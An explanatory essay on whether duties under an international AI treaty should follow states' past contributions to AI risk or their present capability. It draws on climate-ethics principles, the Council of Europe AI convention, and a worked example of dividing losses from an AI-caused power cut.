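# Should AI treaty duties follow past contribution or present capability?

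## What would it mean to base an AI treaty duty on the past or on the present?

A treaty on advanced AI would have to divide duties among very unequal states. A handful of states host firms that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, while most host none. Some started years before others, and wealth follows a different pattern. Governments faced similar inequalities when they began to negotiate over climate change, and much of the vocabulary for arguing about how to divide duties comes from climate ethics and climate law.

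Under a treaty, states might agree to inspect large training runs, in which a developer produces a model by processing huge amounts of data on many thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Inspectors would check the size of each run and whether the developer followed the agreed safety rules. Before inspections begin, negotiators would have to settle which states' developers must accept limits on what they train and who pays the inspectors.

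Suppose four states are negotiating an AI treaty. The pioneer's public bodies or private firms were the first to develop frontier AI, and the latecomer's developers reached the frontier afterwards. The other two states, a rich bystander and a poor one, have no frontier developers. The pioneer proposes that it and the latecomer split all the treaty's duties equally, since their firms now do the same sort of training. The latecomer answers that the pioneer started the race and should pay for policing it. The poor bystander wants both of them to pay. Nobody has yet asked the rich bystander to pay, though it has the most money per head of the four.

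### Four bases, and the time each one refers to

Each delegate relies on a different fact about states. Philosophers have argued over the climate version of this dispute for decades and, according to *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*, have largely converged on three main principles. Governments make much the same arguments. India's national climate plan rejects the idea that a country striving to grow should feel guilty about its development, and Donald Trump also appealed to fairness when he defended leaving the Paris Agreement.

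Under the contributor-pays principle, which environmental lawyers call "polluter pays", agents bear burdens in proportion to how much they contributed to the harm or risk. Latecomers appeal to this principle. Past conduct includes last month's training run as well as the early ones, so negotiators must choose a baseline date from which conduct counts. If they choose a later date, the pioneer's share will usually shrink, because the years when it worked alone no longer count.

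The beneficiary-pays principle assigns burdens in proportion to what agents gain from the risky activity, whether or not they caused it. Whether this bases duties on the past depends on which gains negotiators count. They could count what states have already gained from frontier AI, such as profits, tax receipts or military advantage, in which case the pioneer would probably have gained the most. Or they could estimate what each state stands to gain over the life of the treaty. That might give the rich bystander duties too, if its banks and hospitals come to rely on other countries' models. So two governments can both endorse the principle and still disagree about which states should bear the burdens.

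Under the ability-to-pay principle, states bear burdens according to their wealth, even if they neither caused the problem nor gained from it. The Blog of the APA's *Introducing Climate Ethics* (2021) says that, for climate change, those with greater capacities should meet the costs regardless of their causal contribution. A state's share depends only on how rich it is now, or will be when payment is due.

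The pioneer proposes basing duties on capability, which is not among the climate ethicists' three principles. A capability-based duty depends on which AI systems a state's developers can build now, or on which ones forecasters project they will be able to build. Once the latecomer's developers can train the same systems as the pioneer's, the two states have the same duties, regardless of who got there first. If the formula includes projections, a state whose developers are two years from the frontier might take on duties before they reach it.

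Capability in this sense is different from wealth, though the two are easily confused, partly because climate negotiators use the word "capabilities" for resources in general. Norway is one of the richest countries in the world but has no frontier AI developer, while China has a far lower income per head and developers close behind the American leaders. The reasons for imposing a duty on a state also differ. A state's wealth isn't dangerous, and the case for taking some of it is that the state can spare it, whereas the ability to train a dangerous model is a large part of the danger that inspectors would be there to watch.

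A treaty could also combine these bases. The political philosopher Caney (2009) gives the polluter-pays principle an important role in deciding who should combat climate change, but finds three limitations in it. He argues that the principle needs revision and then turns to ability to pay. Most serious disagreement is probably about how much weight each basis should have and which burden it should govern.

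### Limits, money and compensation

The word "duty" covers several different burdens. A restraint duty forbids building or deploying certain systems, or limits the computing power used for them. A funding duty requires payment for inspection, safety research or help to other states. A repair duty requires compensation or assistance after harm has occurred.

Restraint only has an effect where somebody could otherwise act. If the poor bystander promises not to train frontier models, it gives up nothing today and makes nobody safer today. The limits in the inspection treaty have to cover the developers who can do large training runs, and a latecomer with a spotless history can still have a dangerous model. This is a strong reason to base restraint duties on present capability, at least when deciding who must be subject to limits. Negotiators might still consider history or need when deciding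 how tight each state's limits should be.

They could also favour the latecomer without saying anything about the past. The philosopher Henry Shue's *Global environment and international inequality* (1999) distinguishes several justifications for unequal burdens between rich and poor countries. Some unequal burdens are meant to remove an unfair advantage that those at the top already hold. Others are meant to stop an existing inequality from getting worse by sparing those at the bottom an unfair new disadvantage. (Shue also discusses a guaranteed minimum.) In AI, a complaint that the pioneer should give up part of an unfairly gained lead depends on how it got the lead, whereas a complaint that a cap at today's levels would keep the latecomer permanently in second place depends only on a forecast. Both complaints support a lighter burden for the latecomer, so it is easy to mistake the second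 for an argument about history.

A duty to pay is more flexible, because the state that pays for an inspection need not be the one inspected. The pioneer could fund visits to the latecomer's data centres, or the rich bystander could fund visits to both. The way inspection works doesn't rule out any of the four bases for deciding who pays, and the choice depends much more on fairness and on what states will sign.

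Repair concerns harm that has already happened, so the obvious question is who caused it. Mintz-Woo, a philosopher at University College Cork, writes that some climate harms, possibly stemming from historical emissions, plausibly give rise to duties of compensation. Suppose an AI system trained in the latecomer state damages the power grid of the poor bystander. It would be odd to send the claim for compensation to the rich bystander because it can afford to pay. Assistance is less closely tied to fault, though, and engineers who can get the grid running again would be welcome from any state.

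Governments have based different duties on different grounds before. The United Nations' non-binding *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) does this across several principles. Under Principle 15, states take precautions against environmental damage "according to their capabilities". Principle 13 ties liability and compensation to damage from activities within a state's jurisdiction or control. Under Principle 16, the polluter should "in principle" bear the cost of pollution, but the principle is addressed to national authorities, so it mainly concerns what a government charges its own firms. Principle 18 has the international community help states struck by disasters, and it doesn't mention fault. The declaration doesn't bind anyone drafting an AI treaty, but it makes it less unusual to propose, say, basing duties of restraint on capability and duties of repair on past contribution.

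### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The best-known legal formula for unequal duties, common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), also comes from the Rio Declaration. Under this principle, all states share responsibility for a common problem but bear unequal duties. The formula does not specify why the duties are unequal, and two texts from 1992 give different reasons.

Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration refers to both contribution and resources. Under it, states have a general duty to cooperate in protecting the Earth's ecosystem, and they have common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) "[i]n view of the different contributions to global environmental degradation". In the next sentence, the developed countries acknowledge a responsibility of their own, based on "the pressures their societies place on the global environment" and "the technologies and financial resources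 they command".

Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration is less clearly about history than people sometimes assume. It can be read as supporting historical responsibility, but it does not use the word "historical". Its sentence on contributions gives no date, so it could cover the emissions of 1900 or those of the year before the summit. It also uses the present tense for the pressures that societies "place" on the environment.

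Governments were negotiating a binding treaty at the same time, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Under Article 3(1), in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, the parties should protect the climate system "on the basis of equity" and in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Developed countries therefore "should take the lead". The reference to contributions is gone. The remaining grounds for unequal treatment are "capabilities" and "responsibilities", and the article gives no source for the responsibilities.

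The preamble to the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC) notes that the largest share of historical and current emissions originated in developed countries. But the negotiators deliberately avoided linking that fact to any responsibility for the emissions, according to the Oxford international lawyer Rajamani (2026) in *Untangling the Gordian knot*. She attributes the difference between the two texts to states being more cautious about a legally binding treaty than about a soft-law declaration. The United States was especially cautious, and during the negotiation of Article 3 it proposed several amendments meant to make the principles guidance for the parties and to keep CBDR from spreading beyond the UNFCCC into customary law.

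The word "responsibilities" is left undefined in Article 3(1) of the UNFCCC, and it can mean either blame for having caused something or simply a job to do. The article still covers past contribution under the first meaning, but may not under the second. States argued about this for more than thirty years, until the International Court of Justice read historical contributions into the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) in an advisory opinion of July 2025. A government that wants CBDR in an AI treaty would therefore have to say whether it means the Rio wording or the UNFCCC wording. It would also have to define "capabilities", which in AI could mean money or models.

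### The law in late 2026

The United States is the clearest pioneer because it hosts most of the frontier AI firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. China is the clearest latecomer, as home to the main group of challengers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Britain can claim some of the early work through DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014. No binding AI treaty assigns duties to any of these states according to contribution, benefit, wealth or AI capability.

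The closest thing to a general AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind (Council of Europe, 2026). Every party has the same general duty to keep activities involving AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, though under Article 1(2) a party's measures vary with the severity and probability of adverse impacts. In any country, a system that decides who receives welfare payments would call for more care than one that recommends music.

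Parties also have some choice over how they deal with private firms. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them directly. The European Union will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance*, a 2024 commentary, called this light oversight, given how much private companies dominate the field.

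Article 23(7) even imposes a small funding duty. Any party that is not a member of the Council of Europe must contribute to the costs of the Conference of the Parties, the body in which parties consult, in an amount it agrees with the Council's Committee of Ministers. If they ratified, the United States and Uruguay would both have to contribute because they are not members, whatever their records in AI.

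The convention would do little to support the inspection treaty. It does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most training runs happen at that stage. National defence is outside the convention's scope, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the convention also does not expressly regulate economic and market aspects of AI.

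The convention is also not in force. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database entry, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union but not China. Only the European Union has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union is not a member state, so four more ratifications are needed, including at least three from members. ICT4Peace thought this threshold was low enough for the convention to enter into force early in 2025, which was much too optimistic.

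*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, mentions many proposals for other AI treaties, including conventions with strict safety rules for certain kinds of AI development and global moratoria on particular types of system. Villalobos and Maas say these proposals often neglect treaty design. They prefer a framework convention, which begins with loosely specified obligations and leaves later protocols to fill them in, but they want firm obligations from the start on issues where states already converge. Burden-sharing is unlikely to be one of those issues. The UNFCCC was also a framework convention, and its call for developed countries to "take the lead" became emission targets only through a separate protocol, at Kyoto in 1997. AI negotiators could also leave burden-sharing to a later protocol, but inspectors would have to be paid before that protocol was ready.

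## Do pioneer states owe more because they helped create the risk?

The latecomer in the inspection talks says that the pioneer started the race and should pay for policing it. To turn that complaint into a duty, the latecomer needs an argument connecting what the pioneer did years ago to what it owes now. Climate ethics offers at least two such arguments, but both are about emissions, so it isn't obvious how much of either applies to AI.

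### From the mess to the bill

Henry Shue starts from a rule that parents all over the world teach their children: clean up your own mess. His argument in *Global environment and international inequality* goes roughly like this:

1. A party did something that imposed costs on others.
2. The others did not consent to those costs.
3. The party kept the benefits, and so gained an unfair advantage.
4. Those who lost out may demand that the party carry extra burdens in future, to restore the equality that it upset.
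5. The extra burdens should be at least as large as the unfair advantage.

Climate change fits these steps fairly well. The rich countries industrialised without asking anyone, everybody suffers from the damage to the atmosphere, and the rich kept most of the benefits. Shue adds that his principle is stronger than the polluter-pays rule that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 1974, because he reads that rule as requiring only that prices include the costs of future pollution. Under a rule like the OECD's, the pioneer would pay for the effects of its next training run but not of earlier ones.

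Steps 2 and 3 also look plausible for AI. Nobody asked the poor bystander state whether it wanted frontier AI to exist, and the pioneer's firms have benefited greatly from it. Step 1 is harder, because the latecomer has to show that the pioneer's early work imposed costs on others, or at least a risk of them.

*In Defence of Historical Accountability for Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Neumayer, 2000) reaches a similar conclusion by treating the atmosphere as a shared resource. Neumayer gives three reasons for counting old emissions. First, warming depends on gases that have accumulated over time, and a single year's emissions account for very little of it. Second, the polluter-pays principle covers past polluters as well as present ones. Third, nobody owns the planet's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases, so everyone should have an equal opportunity to use it, wherever and whenever they live.

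Neumayer then turns this into a sum, which he calls a country's historical emission debt:

$$HED_i=\sum_{j=s}^{e}\left(y_i(j)-\frac{Pop_i(j)}{Pop_w(j)}\,y_w(j)\right)$$

Here $y_i(j)$ is the part of country $i$'s emissions from year $j$ that is still in the air at the end of the accounting period, and $y_w(j)$ is the same quantity for the whole world. The fraction is the country's share of world population in that year, and the sum runs from a start year $s$ to an end year $e$. A country that has emitted more than its population share has a positive debt, and the debts of all countries add up to zero. Countries in debt settle it by giving up part of their future emission allowances to the others over an agreed number of years.

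### With fault and without it

Under a fault version of the contributor-pays principle, a state owes only for its wrongdoing, such as letting a firm release a system that the state and the firm both knew was dangerous. Under a strict version, it owes for whatever it caused, even if it was careful.

Shue and Neumayer both do without blame. Shue thinks it would be unfair to punish the owners of early coal-burning factories, say by charging them double or triple damages, but not at all unfair to charge them for the damage itself. His reason is equal respect: someone who breaks a thing and expects another person to clear it up is treating that person as a servant. Neumayer says that historical accountability is about equal shares of the atmosphere and doesn't depend on collective guilt. (Whether ignorance should excuse a pioneer matters much more under the fault version, as does the fact that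 private firms did most of the work.)

The philosopher Ewan Kingston classes both writers as defenders of strict liability and thinks it fits climate change badly. In *Climate justice and temporally remote emissions*, he points out that environmental law usually reserves strict liability for dangerous or unusual activities, whereas everybody has long burned coal and oil. The law also usually requires that people had notice that they would be liable. He also worries that the doctrine has practical reasons behind it, such as the difficulty of convicting people who act maliciously, but no deeper moral ones.

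The case for strict liability is stronger for frontier AI than for coal on the first of these points. Very few firms can carry out the largest training runs, so the activity is certainly unusual, and the states at the inspection talks would be unlikely to attend if they thought it harmless. The case is no stronger on notice, because nobody told the governments of the pioneer states in 2017 that they would one day have to pay for what their laboratories published. A treaty could give notice from the day of signing, which would make strict liability much easier to defend for later contributions than for earlier ones. Deterrence also supports liability only for later contributions, since a rule adopted now cannot change how careful laboratories were in 2017. For the early work, the latecomer can rely only on Shue's fairness argument.

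Kingston also objects that many past emitters have died. By his very rough calculation, people now dead released around half of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1750. Shue replies that a Belgian born in 1975 still benefits from earlier Belgian industry, so the generations are connected. Kingston's objection hardly applies to an AI treaty, because most of the people who built the first large language models are still working, many of them in the same firms, and the states concerned have not changed their borders.

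Even a strict version can exempt contributions below a threshold. In *Who is responsible for the climate change problem?*, Blomfield (2023) observes that supporters of the polluter-pays principle usually count only excessive emitters as polluters. People have to emit something to live, and warming would not have become dangerous if total emissions had stayed within a safe limit. On her reading, the principle rests on unjust contribution, meaning more than a fair share, and a state can exceed its fair share without deserving blame.

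There is no obvious way to define a country's fair share of AI development. Dividing frontier training by population would make the United States a large debtor, since it has about 4% of the world's people and most of the frontier firms. But it isn't clear why anyone should want an equal share of frontier training, or what use a country would have for part of a training run. Neumayer's equal shares make sense for emissions because every country puts gases into the same air. A latecomer state can therefore rely much more on Shue's argument than on Neumayer's, but it must still say which early contributions were unfair to others.

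### What did the pioneers contribute?

The pioneer could have added to today's risk in several ways, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The best evidence is on published methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model and removed its improvements, mostly one at a time. Most of these improvements had raised efficiency by less than a factor of two, and together they had raised it by less than a factor of ten. They then compared older and newer designs at increasing amounts of computing power and found that two changes mattered far more at large scale than at small scale.

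Two advances make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The first was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece after another, to the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. This move accounts for a factor of 352. The second was a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data, which DeepMind published in 2022 under the name Chinchilla. It accounts for a factor of 3.7.

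So two publications that anyone could read may explain most of the progress that the researchers could trace. The estimate is uncertain because their largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and the headline figures are extrapolations. They also don't know which rule many developers followed. And they measured efficiency, which makes a dangerous system cheaper to build without causing anyone to build it.

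Their results also suggest that a published method helps some readers more than others. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. A latecomer with large data centres therefore gained much more from the 2017 paper than the poor bystander did with a few hundred chips. How much the pioneer raised the risk by publishing depended partly on how much computing power its readers already had.

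Released weights are a more direct contribution. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, alter it or train away its refusals. The link between released weights and a particular later system can be easy to prove. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also released several smaller models, some of them built on weights from the American company Meta. But R1 itself was built on DeepSeek's own base model, so the example is little evidence that a pioneer's weights help latecomers reach the frontier.

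Trained talent is harder to assign to a state. Some researchers trained in American universities and laboratories now work for Chinese developers, and presumably took valuable experience with them. Movement in the other direction has been just as important, since many leading researchers in American laboratories took their first degrees in China. If training researchers counts as contributing to the risk, both countries have contributed.

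The pioneer also showed that an approach works, which can save a rival years of doubt. The Chinese search company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Baidu was probably imitating OpenAI in part, but it had been developing the Ernie models since 2019, so ChatGPT may have affected Baidu's schedule more than its plans.

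Pressure on rivals to race is potentially the most serious contribution, because a developer in a hurry may cut its safety tests short. It is also the hardest to prove, because no one knows how much testing the latecomer's firms would have done if the pioneer had gone more slowly. Some of the clearest early pressure was also between two companies in the same country, the United States. Google reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT.

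These arguments concern conduct, so they apply to latecomers as well as pioneers. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have published methods and released weights that developers in other countries use. If a latecomer such as China insists that states owe more for contributing to the risk, it will have to accept the same claim from states that develop AI after it.

### Why a model is not a tonne of carbon

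Neumayer can add emissions up because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time and a tonne has the same effect wherever it came from. By contrast, a frontier language model from 2020 is far weaker than today's, and hardly anyone uses it. If negotiators decided that a model's contribution to risk halves every year, a 2020 model would count for about 1.6% of its original contribution in 2026, so a long record of old training runs would add very little to what a state owes.

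Methane may be a closer comparison for AI models than carbon dioxide. Neumayer notes that methane remains in the atmosphere for only about ten years, and his formula counts only the gas that is left. A formula for AI could treat past models the same way, but with a much shorter life.

Knowledge doesn't decay like this. The Transformer paper is as readable now as in 2017, and developers everywhere still build on it. Released weights persist as well, because a firm can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied, though they matter less as better models appear. So the pioneer's lasting contribution probably consists of what it let out, and the number of years it spent at the frontier is a poor measure of it. A state whose firms trained enormous models in secret for five years might have contributed less to the latecomer's system than a state whose firms trained one small model and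 published everything. (The secret models could be dangerous in themselves, of course, but that is a matter of what the state can do now.)

Even lasting knowledge doesn't add up the way carbon emissions do. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about the same amount, but a second paper describing the same method adds no new knowledge. Contributions to knowledge also have no natural unit. Negotiators could count papers, citations or computing power, but each measure would favour some states over others.

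In climate policy, critics also say that history hardly matters because the countries that emitted most in the past still emit most today. Neumayer reports an estimate that developed countries, with about 21% of the world's population, caused 85.9% of the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1800 and 73.6% of emissions in 1987. He replies that the two figures will diverge as poorer countries industrialise. Something similar could happen in AI. While the pioneer still leads, duties based on past contribution and duties based on present capability both fall mainly on the pioneer, so the choice between them matters much only once the latecomer has caught up.

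### A risk that has not yet done harm

Most of the harm that inspectors would try to prevent has not happened and may never happen. A pioneer state could therefore argue that it owes nothing yet, because it hasn't caused any damage.

Creating a risk seems to be enough to create some duties, even before anyone is harmed. Someone who digs a pit beside a public path ought to put a fence round it before anybody falls in. Climate ethics also treats risk as enough for some duties. Blomfield says that climate change is a moral problem because it puts many things of value at risk of significant harm, and the burdens she discusses include preventing that harm as well as compensating for it. An inspection system helps prevent harm, so a duty to help fund it can begin long before a disaster. A duty to repair harm can begin only once there is a victim, because until then nobody knows whom to compensate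 or for what.

Risk can also impose costs straight away. If banks and hospitals in the poor bystander spend more on computer security because AI has made attacks cheaper, they are paying for something other people did, so Shue's first step holds even without a catastrophe. His second step needs more care. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a 2026 survey, reports that developers in two jurisdictions build the most advanced models, while every jurisdiction buys and relies on them. A hospital that buys a model has presumably agreed to put up with its ordinary faults, but not to have its records stolen by a stranger using a different model.

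How much a pioneer state should pay towards safeguards is much less clear. Forecasters disagree enormously about the chance of an AI disaster, so its share of the expected damage could be almost any amount. Shue measures the burden by the contributor's unfair advantage, which avoids having to forecast the disaster but requires someone to decide which part of the pioneer's profits was unfair.

### Would somebody else have done it anyway?

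The pioneer's best defence is that its work made little difference. Several groups were looking for better network designs in 2017, and if Google's researchers had not published the Transformer, others would probably have found something similar before long.

This defence is stronger for AI than for climate change. If Britain had left its coal in the ground, other countries would not have had to burn the same amount in its place, and any coal they did burn added to the total. But a discovery only has to be made once, so the first discoverer's contribution may be only that the discovery happened sooner.

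Even so, the defence reduces the pioneer's responsibility without removing it. Suppose another laboratory would have published the method two years later. The pioneer then brought the danger forward by two years, which governments might have used to set up an inspectorate. And under the strict version, a contributor is responsible for what it did even if others would have done the same. A burglar who takes a television must give it back even if another burglar would have taken it. If the defence removed all responsibility, every laboratory in a crowded field could point to another that would have published the same method, and none would owe anything.

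The size of the reduction should depend on what would have happened without the pioneer. Gundlach and colleagues face a similar problem in their measurements, where the same series of models can show exponential progress against one baseline algorithm and none against another. "Attention Is All You Need" contributed a great deal compared with a world still using LSTMs, but very little compared with one in which a rival published the same idea the following spring. The problem is worse for racing, because the pioneer says that others would have raced anyway, while the others say that they raced only because of the pioneer.

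A pioneer can also argue that the latecomer chose to follow. Nobody forced the latecomer's firms to build on the published method, and lawyers often treat a second person's free and informed decision as breaking the link between the first person's act and the harm. The latecomer can reply that the choice wasn't very free, since the alternative was to depend permanently on a rival's technology. That reasonably explains why it entered the race, but not why a firm would then skip its safety tests.

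In an essay for the Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015), Shue criticises both sides of the equivalent climate dispute. He says that those who deny historical responsibility and those who claim a licence to develop however they please are both trying to keep the benefits of growth at home while escaping accountability for the costs. Applied to AI, this means that a latecomer that chooses to develop the technology also contributes to the risk, but the pioneer is still the first contributor.

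The pioneer may also point to its safety research, which should earn it some credit under the contributor-pays principle. If the pioneer's laboratories publish a test that reveals when a model will help with an attack, and the latecomer's firms use it, the pioneer has removed some of the risk it added. The credit should depend on whether the research makes the latecomer's systems safer in practice. That is as hard to establish as the pioneer's original contribution to the risk. Wider benefits, such as new medicines, are a separate matter because they don't make a dangerous model safer.

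### A published method and a power cut

Much depends on the version of the principle. Suppose a firm in the pioneer state published a training method six years ago. A firm in the latecomer state used it, with its own chips and data, to build a system that can find and exploit faults in industrial software. The latecomer's firm skipped the usual safety tests, and its government did nothing. The system then got into the poor bystander state's power grid and caused 60 units of losses.

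Suppose also that engineers can work out what would have happened otherwise, which in practice would be very difficult. Without the published method, the latecomer's firm would have built a weaker system and the losses would have been 10. If the firm had used the method and run the tests, the losses would have been 20.

Under the fault version, the pioneer owes nothing as long as its firm had no good reason to expect the danger. The latecomer owes 40, the damage that the missing tests would have prevented. The poor bystander has to bear the remaining 20, which would have occurred even with proper care. But if the pioneer's firm had seen in its own experiments that the method produced systems able to attack power grids, and published the method without warning anyone, the pioneer would be at fault too.

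Under the strict version, the tests don't matter and the two states owe for what they caused. The losses would be 50 lower without the method and 60 lower without the latecomer's system. Those reductions add up to 110, almost twice the actual loss. Blomfield describes the same problem with a flood that costs a community 60, but would have cost 10 without climate change and 20 if an earlier injustice had not left the community vulnerable. She doubts that any particular portion of such a loss can be attributed to the polluters alone. The AI case has the same structure because the method and the latecomer's computing power multiply each other's effect.

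A treaty could still adopt a convention for dividing the loss. One option is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the loss each contributor adds over every possible order of adding them. If the pioneer's method comes first, it causes no loss by itself, and the latecomer's system then adds 60. If the latecomer's system comes first, it adds 10, and the method then adds 50. The pioneer's share is therefore 25 and the latecomer's is 35.

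In general, if the losses without the method would have been $a$, the pioneer owes $(60-a)/2$. If the latecomer could have built nothing harmful without the method, $a$ is 0 and the pioneer owes 30. If the latecomer would have discovered the method on its own in time, $a$ is 60 and the pioneer owes nothing. So the pioneer owes between zero and half of the loss, depending on how far the "somebody else would have done it" objection holds.

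Even a precise answer might not be fair. A bill of 25 for publishing a paper seems high when the bill for building the system and skipping the tests is 35. Blomfield asks whether two parties who contributed equally should owe the same if one acted much more unjustly. It is hard to believe they should.

Some treaties on nuclear accidents avoid these calculations by channelling liability to the operator of the plant. For AI, the operator would probably be the latecomer's firm, and the pioneer would pay nothing. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) discusses channelling for AI and expects disputes like those over the Paris Convention, a nuclear liability treaty. Germany and Austria contested its drafting, and the worry was that channelling puts efficient compensation ahead of justice. The paper also warns that choosing the right party to hold liable may be nearly infeasible in AI, where many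 parties contribute and their contributions are hard to trace.

| Rule | Pioneer pays | Latecomer pays | Poor bystander bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, with a blameless pioneer | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Strict, with averaged shares | 25 | 35 | 0 |
| Strict, with liability channelled to the operator | 0 | 60 | 0 |

The rich bystander could be added to the table. Blomfield argues that people contribute to climate risk by unjustly making others more vulnerable, as well as by emitting. Suppose a company from the rich bystander sold the power grid its control equipment and concealed a fault that allowed the attack to succeed. On Blomfield's wider view of contribution, the rich bystander would share responsibility for the power cut, and the parties would have to recalculate the shares for three contributors.

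## Are pioneers excused by ignorance, or because private firms did the work?

In the example of the power cut, the pioneer owed nothing under the fault version if its firm had no good reason to expect the danger. Real pioneers could make the same defence. They could also point out that companies wrote the papers and trained the models, while governments mostly watched. Climate ethicists have argued for decades about polluters who did not know their emissions were harmful, but whether a state is responsible for what its private firms do is mainly a question of international law.

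### The excuse that ran out in 1990

People usually count as responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have known about it. A mill owner who burned coal in 1850 had the control but not the knowledge, so it seems unfair to hold him liable for warming. Mintz-Woo, in *Compensation Duties*, lists this among the main objections to the polluter-pays principle. Ignorance is an excuse only if it is blameless, so a mill owner who refused to open a letter about the danger would not be excused.

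Simon Caney discussed the ignorance objection in a 2005 article on responsibility for climate change. Climate ethicists usually stop accepting ignorance as an excuse from 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reviews climate science, published its first assessment. Many philosophers think claims of ignorance have been implausible since at least the 1990s, according to Mintz-Woo, who cites Derek Bell's 2011 work. In a 2015 article, Alexa Zellentin examined whether blameless emitters might still owe compensation.

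Some defenders of historical responsibility reply that emissions since 1990 are large enough to support heavy duties by themselves. Daniel Butt instead asks whether knowledge would have changed anything. Emissions have been higher since 1990 than before, so earlier emitters would perhaps have carried on even if they had known, and ignorance is a poor excuse for something a person would have done anyway. The rebuttal is that later behavior is only indirect evidence of what earlier people would have done.

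The argument from recent emissions works well for computing power. If the amount used for frontier training grows fourfold every year, roughly its rate in the early 2020s, the total used by the end of 2023 would be about one sixty-fourth of the total used by the end of 2026. Ignoring the early years would therefore hardly change duties based on computing power, but it would greatly change duties based on published ideas, because the most important ideas came early.

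Butt's question has a mixed answer for AI. The heads of several AI firms signed a public warning about human extinction in 2023 and then kept training larger models, which suggests that an earlier warning would not have stopped them. But OpenAI delayed releasing a model in 2019 because it feared misuse. Developers also had much less money at stake in 2017 than in 2023, so knowing the risks then might have changed their plans more easily.

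### What developers and governments said they knew

AI has no single report equivalent to the IPCC's first assessment of climate change, so negotiators who wanted a baseline date would have to pick one from a scattered record.

| Date | Who | What they said or did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI that December | Wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence |
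| October 2016 | The White House | Published a report concluding that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy |
| February 2019 | OpenAI | Held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it in November |
| September 2021 | The British government | Wrote in its national AI strategy that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI seriously |
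| 16 May 2023 | Altman | Told a US Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong" |
| 30 May 2023 | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with many researchers | Signed a one-sentence statement that made reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war |
| 1 November 2023 | 28 states, including the United States, Britain, China and Australia, and the European Union | Agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |

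Latecomers would want to date the pioneers' knowledge of the danger as early as possible. Altman called the technology a mortal danger in a blog post and then helped to found a company to build it, so he can hardly plead ignorance. But he was writing about machines that nobody knew how to make, and people can fear such machines in general without knowing that a particular paper will bring them closer. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the Transformer, tested it mainly on translation. Altman's post is also poor evidence of what any government knew. The White House considered the risk in 2016 and decided that it could wait, which was probably reasonable at the time.

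The case for 2019 is that OpenAI acted on its fears, even though doing so did some damage to its reputation among researchers. But those fears were mostly about fake news, spam and impersonation, and no great harm followed when the full GPT-2 came out. An outsider could reasonably have thought the warnings were exaggerated.

By 30 May 2023 the firms had lost the excuse, since their own chief executives had signed the extinction statement. One objection to this date is that the statement was a single sentence, with no mechanism, probability or evidence attached, whereas the IPCC's 1990 assessment ran to hundreds of pages. That objection is fairly weak, because anyone who believes that their work has a real chance of killing people should take precautions before the proof arrives. A better one is that firms and researchers signed the statement, while treaty duties would fall on states. (The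 US government could not claim complete ignorance either, as Altman had testified to the Senate two weeks before.)

The Bletchley Declaration avoids this problem because governments themselves made it, and they named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. The United States, Britain and China all signed, so each would be answering only for its own knowledge. However, a government that expects an admission of risk to add to its treaty duties may refuse to sign the next declaration, or stop funding the research behind it. Negotiators could reduce that incentive by basing duties on what a state should have known, regardless of what it admitted.

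The date also excuses many contributions, including the two publications behind most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could trace, which introduced the Transformer and DeepMind's 2022 training rule. A baseline of September 2021 would include the training rule but not the Transformer, which would require a baseline of 2017 or earlier. Britain would find it hard to object to the 2021 baseline, since DeepMind is in London and the British government had just written that it took the long-term risk seriously.

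November 2023 is probably the fairest of these dates for fault-based duties on states. A latecomer that wants to hold the pioneer responsible for what happened in 2017 would have to rely on the strict version, under which ignorance is no defence.

### Dead contributors, and people who would never have been born

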